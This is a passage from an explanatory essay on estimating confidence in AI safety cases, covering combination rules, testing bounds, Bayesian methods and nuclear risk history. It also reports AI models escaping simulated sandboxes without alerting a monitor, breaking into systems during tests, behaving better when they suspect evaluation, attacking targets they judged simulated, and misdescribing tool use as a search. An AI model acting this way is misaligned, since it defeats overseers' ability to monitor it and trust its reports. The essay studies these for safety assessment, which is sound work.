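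Both rules also lower the calculated confidence when a developer states a previously hidden assumption and gives it less than 100%, even though stating it makes the argument easier to check. Assurance 2.0 lets assessors raise the result by hand to compensate, but Barrett and colleagues object that such adjustments are ad hoc and make cases harder to compare.

### Language models as the experts

These calculations need a number for every component, which normally means asking experts. Barrett and colleagues instead used 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, and gave them 40 expert roles, such as macroeconomist or policy analyst. They followed a version of the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates separately, see a summary of everyone's answers and then revise their own. The process stopped when the standard deviation of the answers fell below 10 percentage points,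 or after five rounds. The final figure was an average weighted towards the answers that had changed least between rounds.

The researchers tested the procedure on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. All were posted after December 1, 2023, and have since resolved, while the model's training data ended in October 2023. The panel gave less extreme probabilities than the site's human forecasters and was better calibrated on these questions, even though the humans could use later information. The panel also tended to be wrong more often where its members disagreed more, though this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

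The researchers then asked the panel how likely each of eight defeaters from the cyberattack template was to be upheld. The panel put seven of them between 62% and 73%, and gave 19% to the eighth, that models scheme and get around fine-tuning. Over ten repetitions, the standard deviation for each answer was between 4 and 7 percentage points. Barrett and colleagues see this consistency as an advantage, and expect further work on the template to remove or reduce most of the defeaters.

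The validation gives little reason to trust these figures. A forecaster who knows only the overall share of "yes" outcomes can be perfectly calibrated by giving that share as the answer to every question. The Metaculus questions also had definite answers, while it is hard to think of an event that would settle a defeater such as "Cyber risks may outpace monitoring". The 50 copies of one model learned from the same data, so they are likely to make the same mistakes whatever roles they play.

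Barrett and colleagues leave open whether any practical method of quantification could reach the confidence that catastrophic risks require, and add that even 95% may easily be too low. They still recommend quantifying confidence because it improves the safety case. For example, it helps a developer decide which defeaters to investigate first, based on how likely each is to be upheld, how much it would reduce confidence and how much work it would take to resolve. Practitioners are more sceptical. In an interview study that the paper cites, 13 of 19 had a negative view of quantitative methods and only one had a positive view.

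### Matching the rule to the argument

In late 2025 Bloomfield and Rushby, the inventors of Assurance 2.0, abandoned both rules as general-purpose methods. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) explains that the rules always gave very low confidence in the top-level claim, and that the result barely depended on the argument. They now choose a rule according to how the subclaims support the conclusion. The table applies six of their rules to three subclaims with confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%.

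| How the subclaims support the conclusion | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All are needed, and nobody knows how they are related | sum of doubts | at least 55% |
| All are needed, and they are independent | product | 61% |
| All are needed, and each builds on the one before | product of 90%, 89% and 95%, where the last two assume that the earlier subclaims hold | 76% |
| Each covers a separate share of the situations (50%, 30% and 20%) | weighted average | 86.5% |
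| Each supports the whole conclusion, but the weaker ones add nothing new | highest confidence | 90% |
| Each supports the whole conclusion, and the doubts are independent | 1 minus the product of the doubts | 99.7% |

Depending on the rule used to combine the doubts, the remaining doubt ranges from 45% to 0.3%, a factor of 150, even though the assessor's confidence in the three subclaims stays the same. Choosing a rule is therefore a judgement about the system, and it needs evidence as much as the subclaims do.

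Bloomfield and Rushby also rework the seven-day example. With the side-claims for the evidence included, the confidences in detection, revision and removal are 48%, 81% and 56%, and their product is 21.8%. Barrett and colleagues had worried that the product was inaccurate because the three steps depend on the same people and budget. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that it is exact, because each step presupposes that the previous ones succeeded. They are right if the assessors assumed that detection had succeeded when they gave the figure for revision, and that both had succeeded when they gave the figure for removal.

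### Independent lines of argument

In most of these cases, a conclusion is harder to support the more subclaims it needs. A second line of argument for the same conclusion should make it easier to support. Engineers call an argument with more than one such line multi-legged. In *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, Bloomfield and Littlewood connect multi-legged arguments with the old idea that two heads are better than one. In *The use of multilegged arguments to increase confidence in safety claims*, Littlewood and Wright (2007) compare them to multi-version software, which uses several versions of a program to make a system more reliable.

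Combining independent evidence for the same claim can greatly reduce doubt. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, testing gives 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and an automated analysis gives 90%. If errors in the two are independent, the remaining doubt is 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5%, and confidence rises to 99.5%.

They then suppose that the assessor is only 90% sure that the two lines are different enough, and multiply 99.5% by this figure to get 89.5%. That is less than the 95% from testing alone, so adding favourable evidence appears to have reduced confidence. But the 89.5% is another lower bound that is easy to mistake for a belief. It leaves out the chance that the conclusion is true even if the lines are too similar, although testing would still support the conclusion in that case. If the assessor then falls back on 95%, the result is 0.9 × 0.995 + 0.1 ×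 0.95, or about 99%.

Shared assumptions are a more serious problem. Suppose RobotCorp has two arguments that its checks catch nearly all dangerous code. One uses the trial with planted code, and the other uses a review in which engineers look for dangerous code that passed the checks. Each argument alone leaves a 5% doubt, so if they were independent, the two together would leave 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. But both depend on the engineers knowing what dangerous code looks like. If they don't recognise some kind of dangerous code, they will neither plant it in the trial nor notice it in the review.

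Say that there is a 4% chance that this assumption is false, and that both lines then fail. Each line needs only about another 1% chance of failing for reasons of its own to bring its total to 5%. The chance that both fail is then

0.04 + 0.96 × 0.0104² ≈ 0.0401.

The second line of argument reduces the doubt from 5% to about 4%, instead of 0.25%. Ten more lines based on the same assumption could not bring it below 4%. RobotCorp would gain more from an argument that doesn't need the assumption, for example that a mechanical limit restricts the robots' force regardless of their code.

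### Bayesian networks and Dempster-Shafer theory

A Bayesian network is a diagram for calculating with such dependencies. Each node is an uncertain statement, and the arrows show which statements depend on which others. A table at each node gives its probability for every combination of values of the nodes that point to it. RobotCorp's example is a small network, with one node for whether the engineers recognise dangerous code and arrows from it to the two lines of argument. Software can calculate the probabilities in much larger networks and show which assumption matters most.

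Bloomfield and Rushby recommend these networks for parts of an argument with complicated dependencies. In their software testing example, they used the network to find that the weak point was the method for deciding whether a test result was correct. They admit that the probabilities were "plucked from the air" but think the relationships matter more than the values. A network can't be generated automatically from a safety case, because the case doesn't record which doubts are related and someone who already knows has to supply that information.

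Dempster-Shafer theory lets an assessor divide their belief between "safe", "unsafe" and "either", say 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. The belief in safety is then 0.6, and its plausibility, which is 1 minus the belief in "unsafe", is 0.9. An assessor with no evidence can put everything on "either", whereas ordinary probability would require a number such as 50%. This is attractive for new AI systems, about which people often know little. But the theory gives no single fair price for a bet on safety, so on the betting account it doesn't state a degree of belief. Researchers also disagree about how to combine evidence from several sources and have proposed many rules for doing so.

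### NASA's counterexamples

NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, reviewed twelve proposals to see whether methods like these could be trusted in decisions to put critical systems into service. Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster-Shafer theory or a relative of it, and one used weighted averages. They tried to reproduce each proposal's example and then changed it to see whether the answer remained plausible. They found counterexamples to nine of the twelve. The other three had no worked example they could reproduce or adapt.

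One counterexample concerns a Dempster-Shafer method by Ayoub and colleagues, which scores how far the evidence supports each claim. The NASA version has 21 hazards. Formal proofs show that the design has eliminated the first 20, and each proof gets a support score of 0.8. A fault analysis and some tests cover the last hazard, with a combined score of 0.815. The method averages the scores to find the support for the claim that the system deals with every hazard:

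(20 × 0.8 + 0.815) / 21 ≈ 0.801.

Now suppose that someone entered the wrong premises into the theorem prover for hazard 20, so that the proof doesn't show what it was meant to show. Its score drops to 0.05, and the average becomes

(19 × 0.8 + 0.05 + 0.815) / 21 ≈ 0.765.

The system now has a hazard with almost no evidence that anyone has dealt with it, yet overall support has fallen by less than 0.04. Ayoub and colleagues would accept an argument when its support is high compared with the remaining uncertainty, which is about 0.1 here, so this argument still passes. Averaging the scores causes the problem. If the scores were probabilities, their average would be the chance that a randomly chosen hazard is under control, but the claim requires all of them to be.

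A Bayesian network by Zhao and colleagues had a similar fault. When Graydon and Holloway lowered confidence in the completeness of the hazard list from 85% to 0.1%, the calculated confidence in the system's safety fell only from 89.5% to 86.4%. A method by Cyra and Górski had the opposite fault. It multiplied beliefs, so it gave very low confidence in a system with 20 hazards even when there was high confidence or better that each hazard was under control. It gave the same rating to a system with almost no evidence about one of its hazards, so no pass mark could have accepted the first system and rejected the second.

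Graydon and Holloway also found very little evidence that any of the methods worked. One team ran an experiment with 31 master's students, and another surveyed 21 safety experts, 13 of whom agreed that the team's method would make assessments more accurate. The other teams relied on illustrations. Graydon and Holloway suggest testing whether different people get similar results from the same argument, and whether systems with higher calculated confidence have fewer accidents. They note that passing the first test is necessary but not sufficient, because a method that always reported "medium" would pass it. The same limit applies to the language-model panel, which gave repeatable answers about defeaters, because there is nothing to check those answers against.

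### The case for quantifying anyway

Bloomfield and Rushby answer each of the NASA counterexamples. They mainly reply that under Assurance 2.0, nobody would have calculated a number for the argument with the void proof, because reviewers would have found the claim about hazard 20 unsupported and stopped until someone fixed it. Reviewers would also have stopped at a list of hazards that nobody trusts. When confidence in the list is 85%, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply by that figure and get 76.5% rather than 89.5%.

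This works, but it leaves the most important decision to a yes-or-no judgement made before the calculation. An average can still hide a claim that reviewers only just accepted. If the evidence for hazard 20 had scored 0.6 and reviewers had accepted it, overall support would have been 0.79. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that confidence figures throughout the argument expose weak claims that a plain "true" would conceal. But then the figure for hazard 20 provides the warning, and the total adds nothing to it.

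They also keep a weighted average for arguments that divide the possible situations into separate parts. In their example, one hazard accounts for 60% of the risk, another for 30% and everything else for 10%, with confidences of 90%, 95% and 80%. The average, 90.5%, is correct for the claim that the system will cope with whichever situation arises. The claim that the design has eliminated every hazard requires all three parts to hold, so the confidence is the product, which is only 68% if the parts are independent. A reader therefore needs to know exactly what is being claimed to interpret the percentage.

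Another NASA objection was that averages depend on how analysts divide up the hazards. Two claims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%, but replacing the first with ten claims at 95% raises the average to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby call the example contrived, since smaller pieces of evidence would normally deserve less confidence. A better answer is that the weights should represent shares of the risk. Ten pieces of one claim would then share its original weight, and the average would stay at 72.5%. But someone has to estimate those shares, and Graydon and Holloway found equal weights in every published example of an argument over hazards that gave weights.

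A more general defence of numbers is that words, the alternative, have failed too. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion, which failed partly because decision-makers interpreted "fair chance" differently. Numbers make such disagreements visible. But Graydon and Holloway worry that numbers also look precise, so readers may trust an untested calculation more than an untested opinion. Bloomfield and Rushby have shown that their method avoids the known counterexamples, but not that its results match how real systems perform.

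In any case, they would use the results only to compare arguments, find weak points, and decide how much work can safely be saved on less critical systems. *Confidence Measures*, a set of slides from SRI, the research institute where Rushby works, goes further and states that probabilistic doubt "is not used for overall decisions". A developer could therefore follow the method in full, calculate its confidence in the top-level claim, and still have to decide separately how likely the claim is to be true.

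## How small a failure rate can testing support?

The most direct evidence that a system seldom fails is a long run of trials in which it didn't fail. Suppose a system fails in each trial with the same probability p, and no trial affects another. It gets through one trial with probability 1 − p and through n trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

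(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

After 3,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 in 1,000. A bound of 1 in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. A single failure in n trials raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so a tester who sees one needs nearly 60% more trials to support the same bound.

RobotCorp wants to claim that the chance of unacceptable harm is below 1 in 10,000 over three months. If each trial is a three-month deployment, the company needs 30,000 trials without harm, or 7,500 years of operation. Counting tasks instead doesn't reduce the testing needed. If the agent does 1,000 tasks in three months and any of them could cause the harm, the rate per task has to be below 1 in 10 million. Showing that takes 30 million tasks without harm, which is also 7,500 years of operation. Showing that the rate is below Buhl and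 colleagues' threshold of 1 in 10 million a year would take 30 million years.

The 95% here means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, a tester would get through the trials without a failure less than 5% of the time. It is not a degree of belief that the rate is below the bound, which would also depend on what the tester believed before the trials.

### What the tester thought beforehand

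In Bayesian statistics, a prior is a set of degrees of belief about the failure rate before testing, and the trials then update it. A uniform prior treats all rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n clean trials, the degree of belief that the rate is below b is then

1 − (1 − b)ⁿ⁺¹,

which reaches 95% when b is about 3/n, as before. The expected failure rate, which is also the probability that the next trial fails, is 1/(n + 2).

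A uniform prior is a strange belief to hold about a finished product, because it assigns a 50% chance that the product fails more than half the time and only a one in a million chance that its failure rate is below 1 in a million. The table shows what three testers should conclude from the same 1,000 trials without a failure.

| Prior | Expected failure rate afterwards | 95% sure that the rate is below |
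|---|---|---|
| All rates from 0 to 1 equally likely | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 330 |
| Every order of magnitude from 1 in 100 million up to 1 equally likely | 1 in 11,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 50% that the system never fails, otherwise uniform | 1 in a million | any positive rate (99.9% sure that it never fails) |

The expected rates differ by a factor of 1,000. The third tester's is so low because a system with a rate drawn from the uniform prior would almost never survive 1,000 trials, so the tester concludes that the system is probably perfect. But 1,000 trials can't distinguish a perfect system from one that fails once in 10 million, and the third tester had nearly ruled out the latter before testing began.

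### Software for aircraft

Engineers met this problem in software for aircraft and other life-critical systems. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a requirement of at most a 1 in a billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this requirement fails about once in 10 billion hours, so someone testing a single copy would wait 1.14 million years on average for the first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the average wait to 114 years, but Butler and Finelli thought that costs rarely allowed more than ten.

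A limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours is less extreme than it looks. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

Some hoped to extrapolate from how programs improve as programmers fix them. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli reanalysed, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. They fitted a straight line to the logarithms of these figures and extended it to the level the mission would require. The program would reach that level after 23 fixes, but testers would need about 340,000 years to find the 23rd bug.

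Another hope was to build a reliable system out of less reliable parts, as RobotCorp's argument tries to do. About 300 trials without a failure would support the claim that the agent writes dangerous code in at most 1 in 100 tasks, and another 300 would support the claim that the checks miss at most 1 in 100 dangerous pieces. Multiplying the two rates gives 1 in 10,000 per task. Littlewood and Strigini explain why this fails for programs that separate teams write to back each other up. Some inputs are harder than others, so when one program fails, the input was probably a difficult one and the other program is more likely to fail too. RobotCorp's checks may likewise do worst on the tasks where the agent goes wrong. To find out, the company would have to test the agent and the checks together, and n trials without a failure would again support a failure rate of only about 3/n for the whole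 system.

Littlewood and Strigini also ask what a clean record implies about the future. Suppose a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, and an observer began with no opinion about its failure rate, in the sense that every rate was equally likely. The probability that it runs for another t hours without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

The observer should therefore give even odds that the program will run without failure for another period as long as the one it has already completed. For a period ten times as long, the probability is 1 in 11.

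A stronger conclusion requires a stronger prior. In one of their examples, an observer wants to give even odds that a program will run for a million hours without failing, after testing it for only 1,000 hours. One prior that leads to this result puts the probability at 45.8% before the test, and the test raises it only to 50%.

Such a prior could come from a developer's record with earlier products, which Anthropic's August argument partly relies on. Littlewood and Strigini apply the rule for the uniform prior here as well. If all of a company's last ten models met some safety target, the rule gives a 1 in 12 chance that the next one won't. They think even this is optimistic because it assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and nobody has a good measure of how similar two pieces of software are.

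Developers may succeed in making very reliable software, but Littlewood and Strigini argue that they would not know it until the software had been in use for a very long time. British nuclear guidance dealt with this by barring anyone from assuming that safety-critical software failed less often than once in 10,000 demands.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

A full prior assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and few assessors can defend that much detail. Bishop, Littlewood, Strigini, Zhao and colleagues developed conservative Bayesian inference, which requires less detail. As *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes it, the assessor states only the part of the prior that the evidence supports. The method then gives the least favourable result from all the priors consistent with that statement.

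Suppose a RobotCorp engineer is 90% sure before testing that the agent causes a dangerous fault in at most 1 in 100,000 tasks, and has no view on how the other 10% of the probability is distributed. The agent then does 30,000 tasks without a dangerous fault. How confident can the engineer be that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000?

The worst prior puts the whole 90% at exactly 1 in 100,000, because a clean record is less likely there than at any lower rate. It puts the other 10% just above 1 in 10,000, where the claim is false but a clean record is as likely as it can be. The chance of 30,000 clean tasks is 0.741 at the first rate and 0.050 at the second, so the engineer's confidence is at least

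(0.9 × 0.741) / (0.9 × 0.741 + 0.1 × 0.050) ≈ 0.993.

This is easy to defend because even a hostile reviewer who accepts the initial 90% and the test results can't get an answer below 99.3%, whatever they think about the remaining 10%.

But nobody believes the prior that produced it, which allows only two failure rates, exactly 1 in 100,000 and just above 1 in 10,000. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) calls such priors "degenerate" and notes that some of them may not strictly satisfy the assessor's own conditions.

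The worst prior also changes with the claimed rate. If RobotCorp wants to claim a rate of at most 1 in 50,000, the spare 10% moves to just above 1 in 50,000, and the guaranteed confidence is 92.4%. No single person could hold both priors. If the claim is 1 in 100,000, the spare 10% sits just above that rate, where a clean record is practically as likely as at the rate itself. The guaranteed confidence then stays at 90% even after a billion clean tasks, although any real engineer would be almost certain by then. As assessors specify more of the prior, the results approach ordinary Bayesian inference. Until then, the figure is a lower bound on the assessor's confidence, much like the figure from adding up doubts.

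The example also assumes that the trials are independent, an assumption that *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) aims to remove. This assumption matters a great deal for language models. Suppose a developer runs 3,000 prompts 1,000 times each and sees no failures. If failure depends entirely on the prompt, those three million runs amount to only 3,000 independent trials, and the bound is 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in a million.

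### Forecasting behaviour that has not appeared yet

AI developers can run far more copies of a model than NASA could run flight computers, but the models also get far more use. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets typically contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models answer billions a day. The researchers try to learn more from each trial than whether the model passed or failed.

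Their method relies on the fact that a model can answer the same query differently each time. They estimate each test query's elicitation probability, the chance that an answer shows the unwanted behaviour. Two queries can both pass the test even if this probability is 1 in 100 for one and 1 in 10 million for the other. They convert each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p). Extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample, suggests that the highest score expected among n queries often rises linearly with ln n. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the number of queries expected in use.

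Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts on queries that sought instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From at most 1,000 queries, they predicted the elicitation probability of the riskiest query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

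The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The average absolute error was below 0.02, so many of the big misses probably concerned tiny probabilities, but a safety case for catastrophic harm depends on tiny probabilities. The longest extrapolations covered about three orders of magnitude, while going from 1,000 test queries to a billion would take six. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue, and they have tested it over a longer range than anyone could test the bug-fixing models, but it still extends beyond the data.

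OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) tests an unreleased model by having it reply in real past conversations and counting how often it misbehaves. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that the study used about 1.3 million conversations and four models, and that the researchers fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at data from its use. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5 and the worst by about 10, according to The Daily Pac's *OpenAI’s Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026). When the rate of a type of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. Across all categories, though, it had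 no clear advantage over assuming that the new model would behave like the old one.

These are good forecasts of fairly common faults. The only new kind of fault that turned up in ChatGPT was a model using a browser tool as a calculator and presenting this as a search. For a fault that never appears, the number of conversations still limits how low a failure rate they can support. Even if all 1.3 million conversations had gone to one model without a single case, the upper bound on the rate would be about 1 in 430,000.

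### Attackers, new uses and missed failures

All of these calculations assume that the trials resemble actual use, an assumption that attackers deliberately break. If one prompt in a billion makes a model give instructions for a weapon, a million random prompts have a 0.1% chance of including it, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time and pass it on. The relevant probability is then the chance that somebody finds the prompt, which depends on how hard people look. Jones and colleagues limit their claims to attackers who don't adapt to the model, and leave changes in the kinds of query to later work.

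Ordinary use changes as well. OpenAI's researchers found that misbehaviour rates often varied more during one model's deployment than between successive models. Changes to the system prompt, the standing instructions the company gives the model, may explain part of this. A rate that was accurate in the week of release may therefore be wrong a month later, even though the model is the same.

Testers also have to notice the failures. If they detect only a fraction c of them, a record with no detected failures supports a bound of 3/(cn) instead of 3/n. In one AISI experiment, researchers had models try to break out of simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked their actions but did not read their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the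 research. Someone who counted only alarms would have missed at least 45% of the attempts, so the bound would be at least 1.8 times as large. That correction is modest, but it requires an estimate of c, which is hard to make because it depends on how many failures went unnoticed.

The estimated failure rate also depends on what counts as a trial, as the break-ins during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests show. Anthropic found the first three among about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. After finding the fourth elsewhere, it scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others as severe. Three in 141,000 is 1 in 47,000, while four in 481 million is about 1 in 120 million. The second rate is about 2,600 times lower, mainly because most of the added transcripts gave Claude no opportunity to break into anything. A developer could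 therefore make its failure rate look reassuring by choosing the larger denominator.

### Models that recognise tests

A flight computer given the same inputs behaves the same way in the laboratory as in the air, but an AI model may behave differently if it recognises that it is, or may be, under test. This recognition is called evaluation awareness. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that in 96% of runs of one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

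Suppose a developer had three million clean runs of this kind and wanted to know how the model behaves when it does not suspect a test. Only 4% of the runs, or 120,000, would bear directly on that question, and they support a bound of 1 in 40,000 instead of 1 in a million. This correction is rough. Some of the discarded runs may be good evidence, because a model can wonder whether it is in a test and still behave as it would anywhere else. The remaining 4% may also include runs in which the model had suspicions that it did not write down.

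The correction therefore depends on how much the suspicion changes behaviour, and there is little evidence on that. In peralice's *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs of a task designed to tempt it, but in only 7% when told in the prompt that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it tentative, but a tester who saw only the 7% would have underestimated the 34% rate by a factor of about five.

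*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's own audit found that in 43% of transcripts, Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the size or direction of this awareness's effect.

A model that thinks nothing is real may behave worse as well as better, so the direction of the effect is uncertain. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the AISI hacking incident and found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. They doubt that this excuses the model, since it also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They advise testers to count bad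 behaviour as important evidence even when the model appears to think it is in a simulation. Good behaviour under the same suspicion deserves less weight, because a model that behaved well whenever it suspected a test could produce a clean record of any length, whatever it did elsewhere.

Replaying real conversations reduces the problem of models recognising tests. In OpenAI's study, models showed signs of evaluation awareness about as often in the simulated deployment as in real use, and more often in traditional tests. But the method can only replay situations that have already come up. A developer worried that a model would sabotage safety research or copy itself to outside computers will find few opportunities for either in old chat logs. The developer therefore has to invent them, and the model may recognise that they are invented.

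## How did probabilities of disaster fare in nuclear power, spaceflight and aviation?

In the 1970s nuclear engineers, like AI developers now, could not show from experience alone that a disaster was sufficiently unlikely. No large American power reactor had yet melted its fuel, but too few reactors had run for long enough to settle the question. The engineers therefore calculated the probability of a meltdown from a model of the plant. In their method, probabilistic risk assessment, analysts list accident sequences and calculate how often each should occur and how much harm it would do. Enough disasters have happened since then to provide a rough check on such figures.

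### Three questions and an event tree

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On the Quantitative Definition of Risk*, split the question "What is the risk?" into three. What can go wrong? How likely is it? What are the consequences if it does? One answer to all three is a triplet of a scenario S, its likelihood L and its consequence X, and the risk is the complete set of triplets:

R = {(S₁, L₁, X₁), (S₂, L₂, X₂), …}.

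It is difficult to make the list of scenarios complete. Kaplan and Garrick suggested adding one entry for all the scenarios nobody had thought of, but an analyst must then assign that entry a likelihood without knowing what it contains. Garrick later named incompleteness as the foremost criticism of quantitative risk analysis.

Analysts usually find the scenarios with an event tree, which starts from one fault and branches at each safety system that could stop the accident. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of a reactor's operation. The emergency cooling has two pumps. Either can cool the core alone, and each fails to start 1 time in 100. If both fail, the core melts, and radioactivity then escapes the containment building 1 time in 10.

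| Emergency cooling | Containment | Consequence | Calculation | Frequency per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| works | not needed | no melt | 0.001 × 0.9999 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| fails | holds | melt, small release | 0.001 × 0.0001 × 0.9 | 9 in 100 million |
| fails | fails | melt, large release | 0.001 × 0.0001 × 0.1 | 1 in 100 million |

The figure of 0.0001 for the cooling comes from a fault tree, which works backwards from a failure to its causes. Both pumps have to fail, so the analyst multiplies 0.01 by 0.01, which assumes that the failures are independent. If the pumps share a power supply that fails 1 time in 1,000, the chance of losing both is about 0.0011, and an analyst who overlooks the supply will underestimate how often the core melts by a factor of 11. Engineers call it a common cause failure when one fault disables both pumps.

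### The Reactor Safety Study

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which engineers usually call by its report number, WASH-1400, was the first to apply this method to whole nuclear plants. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, directed about 60 people for three years at a cost of about $4 million. Earlier estimates of accident probabilities had been very inconsistent. The project began at the Atomic Energy Commission, where one official, Stephen Hanauer, asked, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" (quoted in the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*).

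Rasmussen's team put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, or 1 in 200 per year across the 100 reactors that the United States expected to have by about 1980. It expected most melts to do little harm outside the plant. The team put the chance that an accident at any of the 100 reactors would kill 1,000 people or more at 1 in a million per year, about the same as the chance that a meteorite would. It gave its accident probabilities an uncertainty of a factor of 5 in either direction, which for core melts would mean a range from 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 100,000 per reactor per year. The team conceded that it could not prove it had considered every accident sequence, but thought it unlikely that it had missed one that would change the overall risk significantly.

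Operating experience could support only a small part of this estimate. By 1978, the largest commercial reactors had run for about 300 reactor-years without a core melt. By the 3/n rule for records with no failures, that supports an upper bound of about 1 in 100 per reactor-year. The remaining factor of 200, which lowers the figure to about 1 in 20,000, had to come from the model.

The study drew so much criticism that in 1977 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates American reactors, appointed a committee under the physicist Harold Lewis to review it. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) thought the method sound and the study conscientious. They could not tell whether its probabilities were too high or too low, but were sure that its error bounds were "greatly understated".

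Lewis and colleagues had found errors in both directions and had no way to weigh them against each other. Rasmussen's team had not allowed for operators who improvise in an emergency, as the staff of the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama did during a fire in 1975, and had used cautious values from the regulations throughout. Both choices made the estimate too high. The team had also treated common cause failures inadequately and might have missed some accident sequences, which would make the estimate too low. Lewis and colleagues were also not persuaded that fires and earthquakes contributed as little as the study claimed. The logic trees for a real plant have perhaps billions of paths, and some faults don't fit a tree at all, such as a leaking valve, which is neither open nor closed. The committee concluded that nobody can make such trees mathematically complete, so any result remains open to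 doubt and revision.

Lewis and colleagues did not object to subjective probabilities as such. They pointed out that the final odds at a racetrack are subjective and match the results remarkably well over the long run. But Rasmussen's team lacked the experience that bettors get from thousands of races, because it had never seen a large reactor melt. One committee member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could apply the method well enough to be highly confident of a probability far below the limit set by experience.

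On January 18, 1979, the commission accepted these findings. In Hendrie (1979), a statement its chairman sent to Congress, it withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and said it no longer regarded the estimate of overall risk as reliable. In 1975 it had praised the same estimate as realistic, objective and meaningful. The regulator had first published the figure as something it believed, but now treated it as the output of a model it would not vouch for.

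The Rasmussen study's estimate may never have been anyone's considered belief. Rasmussen's team aimed for a realistic figure but combined its best guesses about some parts of the plant with deliberately cautious values for others. Anyone who thought every input was either accurate or too pessimistic would expect the true risk to be lower than the total, apart from anything the model left out. Lewis said in *Nuclear Reactors*, a television broadcast of The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, that he thought Rasmussen agreed that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty.

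### Three Mile Island and the count of melted cores

On March 28, 1979, ten weeks after the commission's statement, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its normal supply of cooling water and shut down. A relief valve stuck open and let coolant escape. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted, but little radioactivity got out.

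The study's ranking of dangers held up well at Three Mile Island. It had identified unplanned shutdowns, small leaks and human error as important contributors to the risk, and all three played a part in the accident. Six months earlier, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the regulator was not giving these dangers enough priority.

The accident was weaker evidence about the absolute figure. American reactors had by then run for several hundred reactor-years. If the total was 400, a rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year gives a 2% chance of at least one core melt, and the upper end of the stated range, 1 in 4,000, gives about 10%. One accident therefore suggests that the estimate was too low but can't prove it.

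How far the longer record departs from Rasmussen's rate depends on whether one counts accidents or melted cores. Power reactors worldwide have now run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so his rate predicts one core melt. Three major accidents have melted five cores: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima in 2011. That is one core per 4,000 reactor-years, or one accident per 6,700. If Rasmussen's rate were right, the chance of three or more independent accidents would be about 8%, and the chance of five or more would be 0.4%. The 0.4% figure is misleading because it treats all five melts as independent, when one tsunami caused the three at Fukushima.

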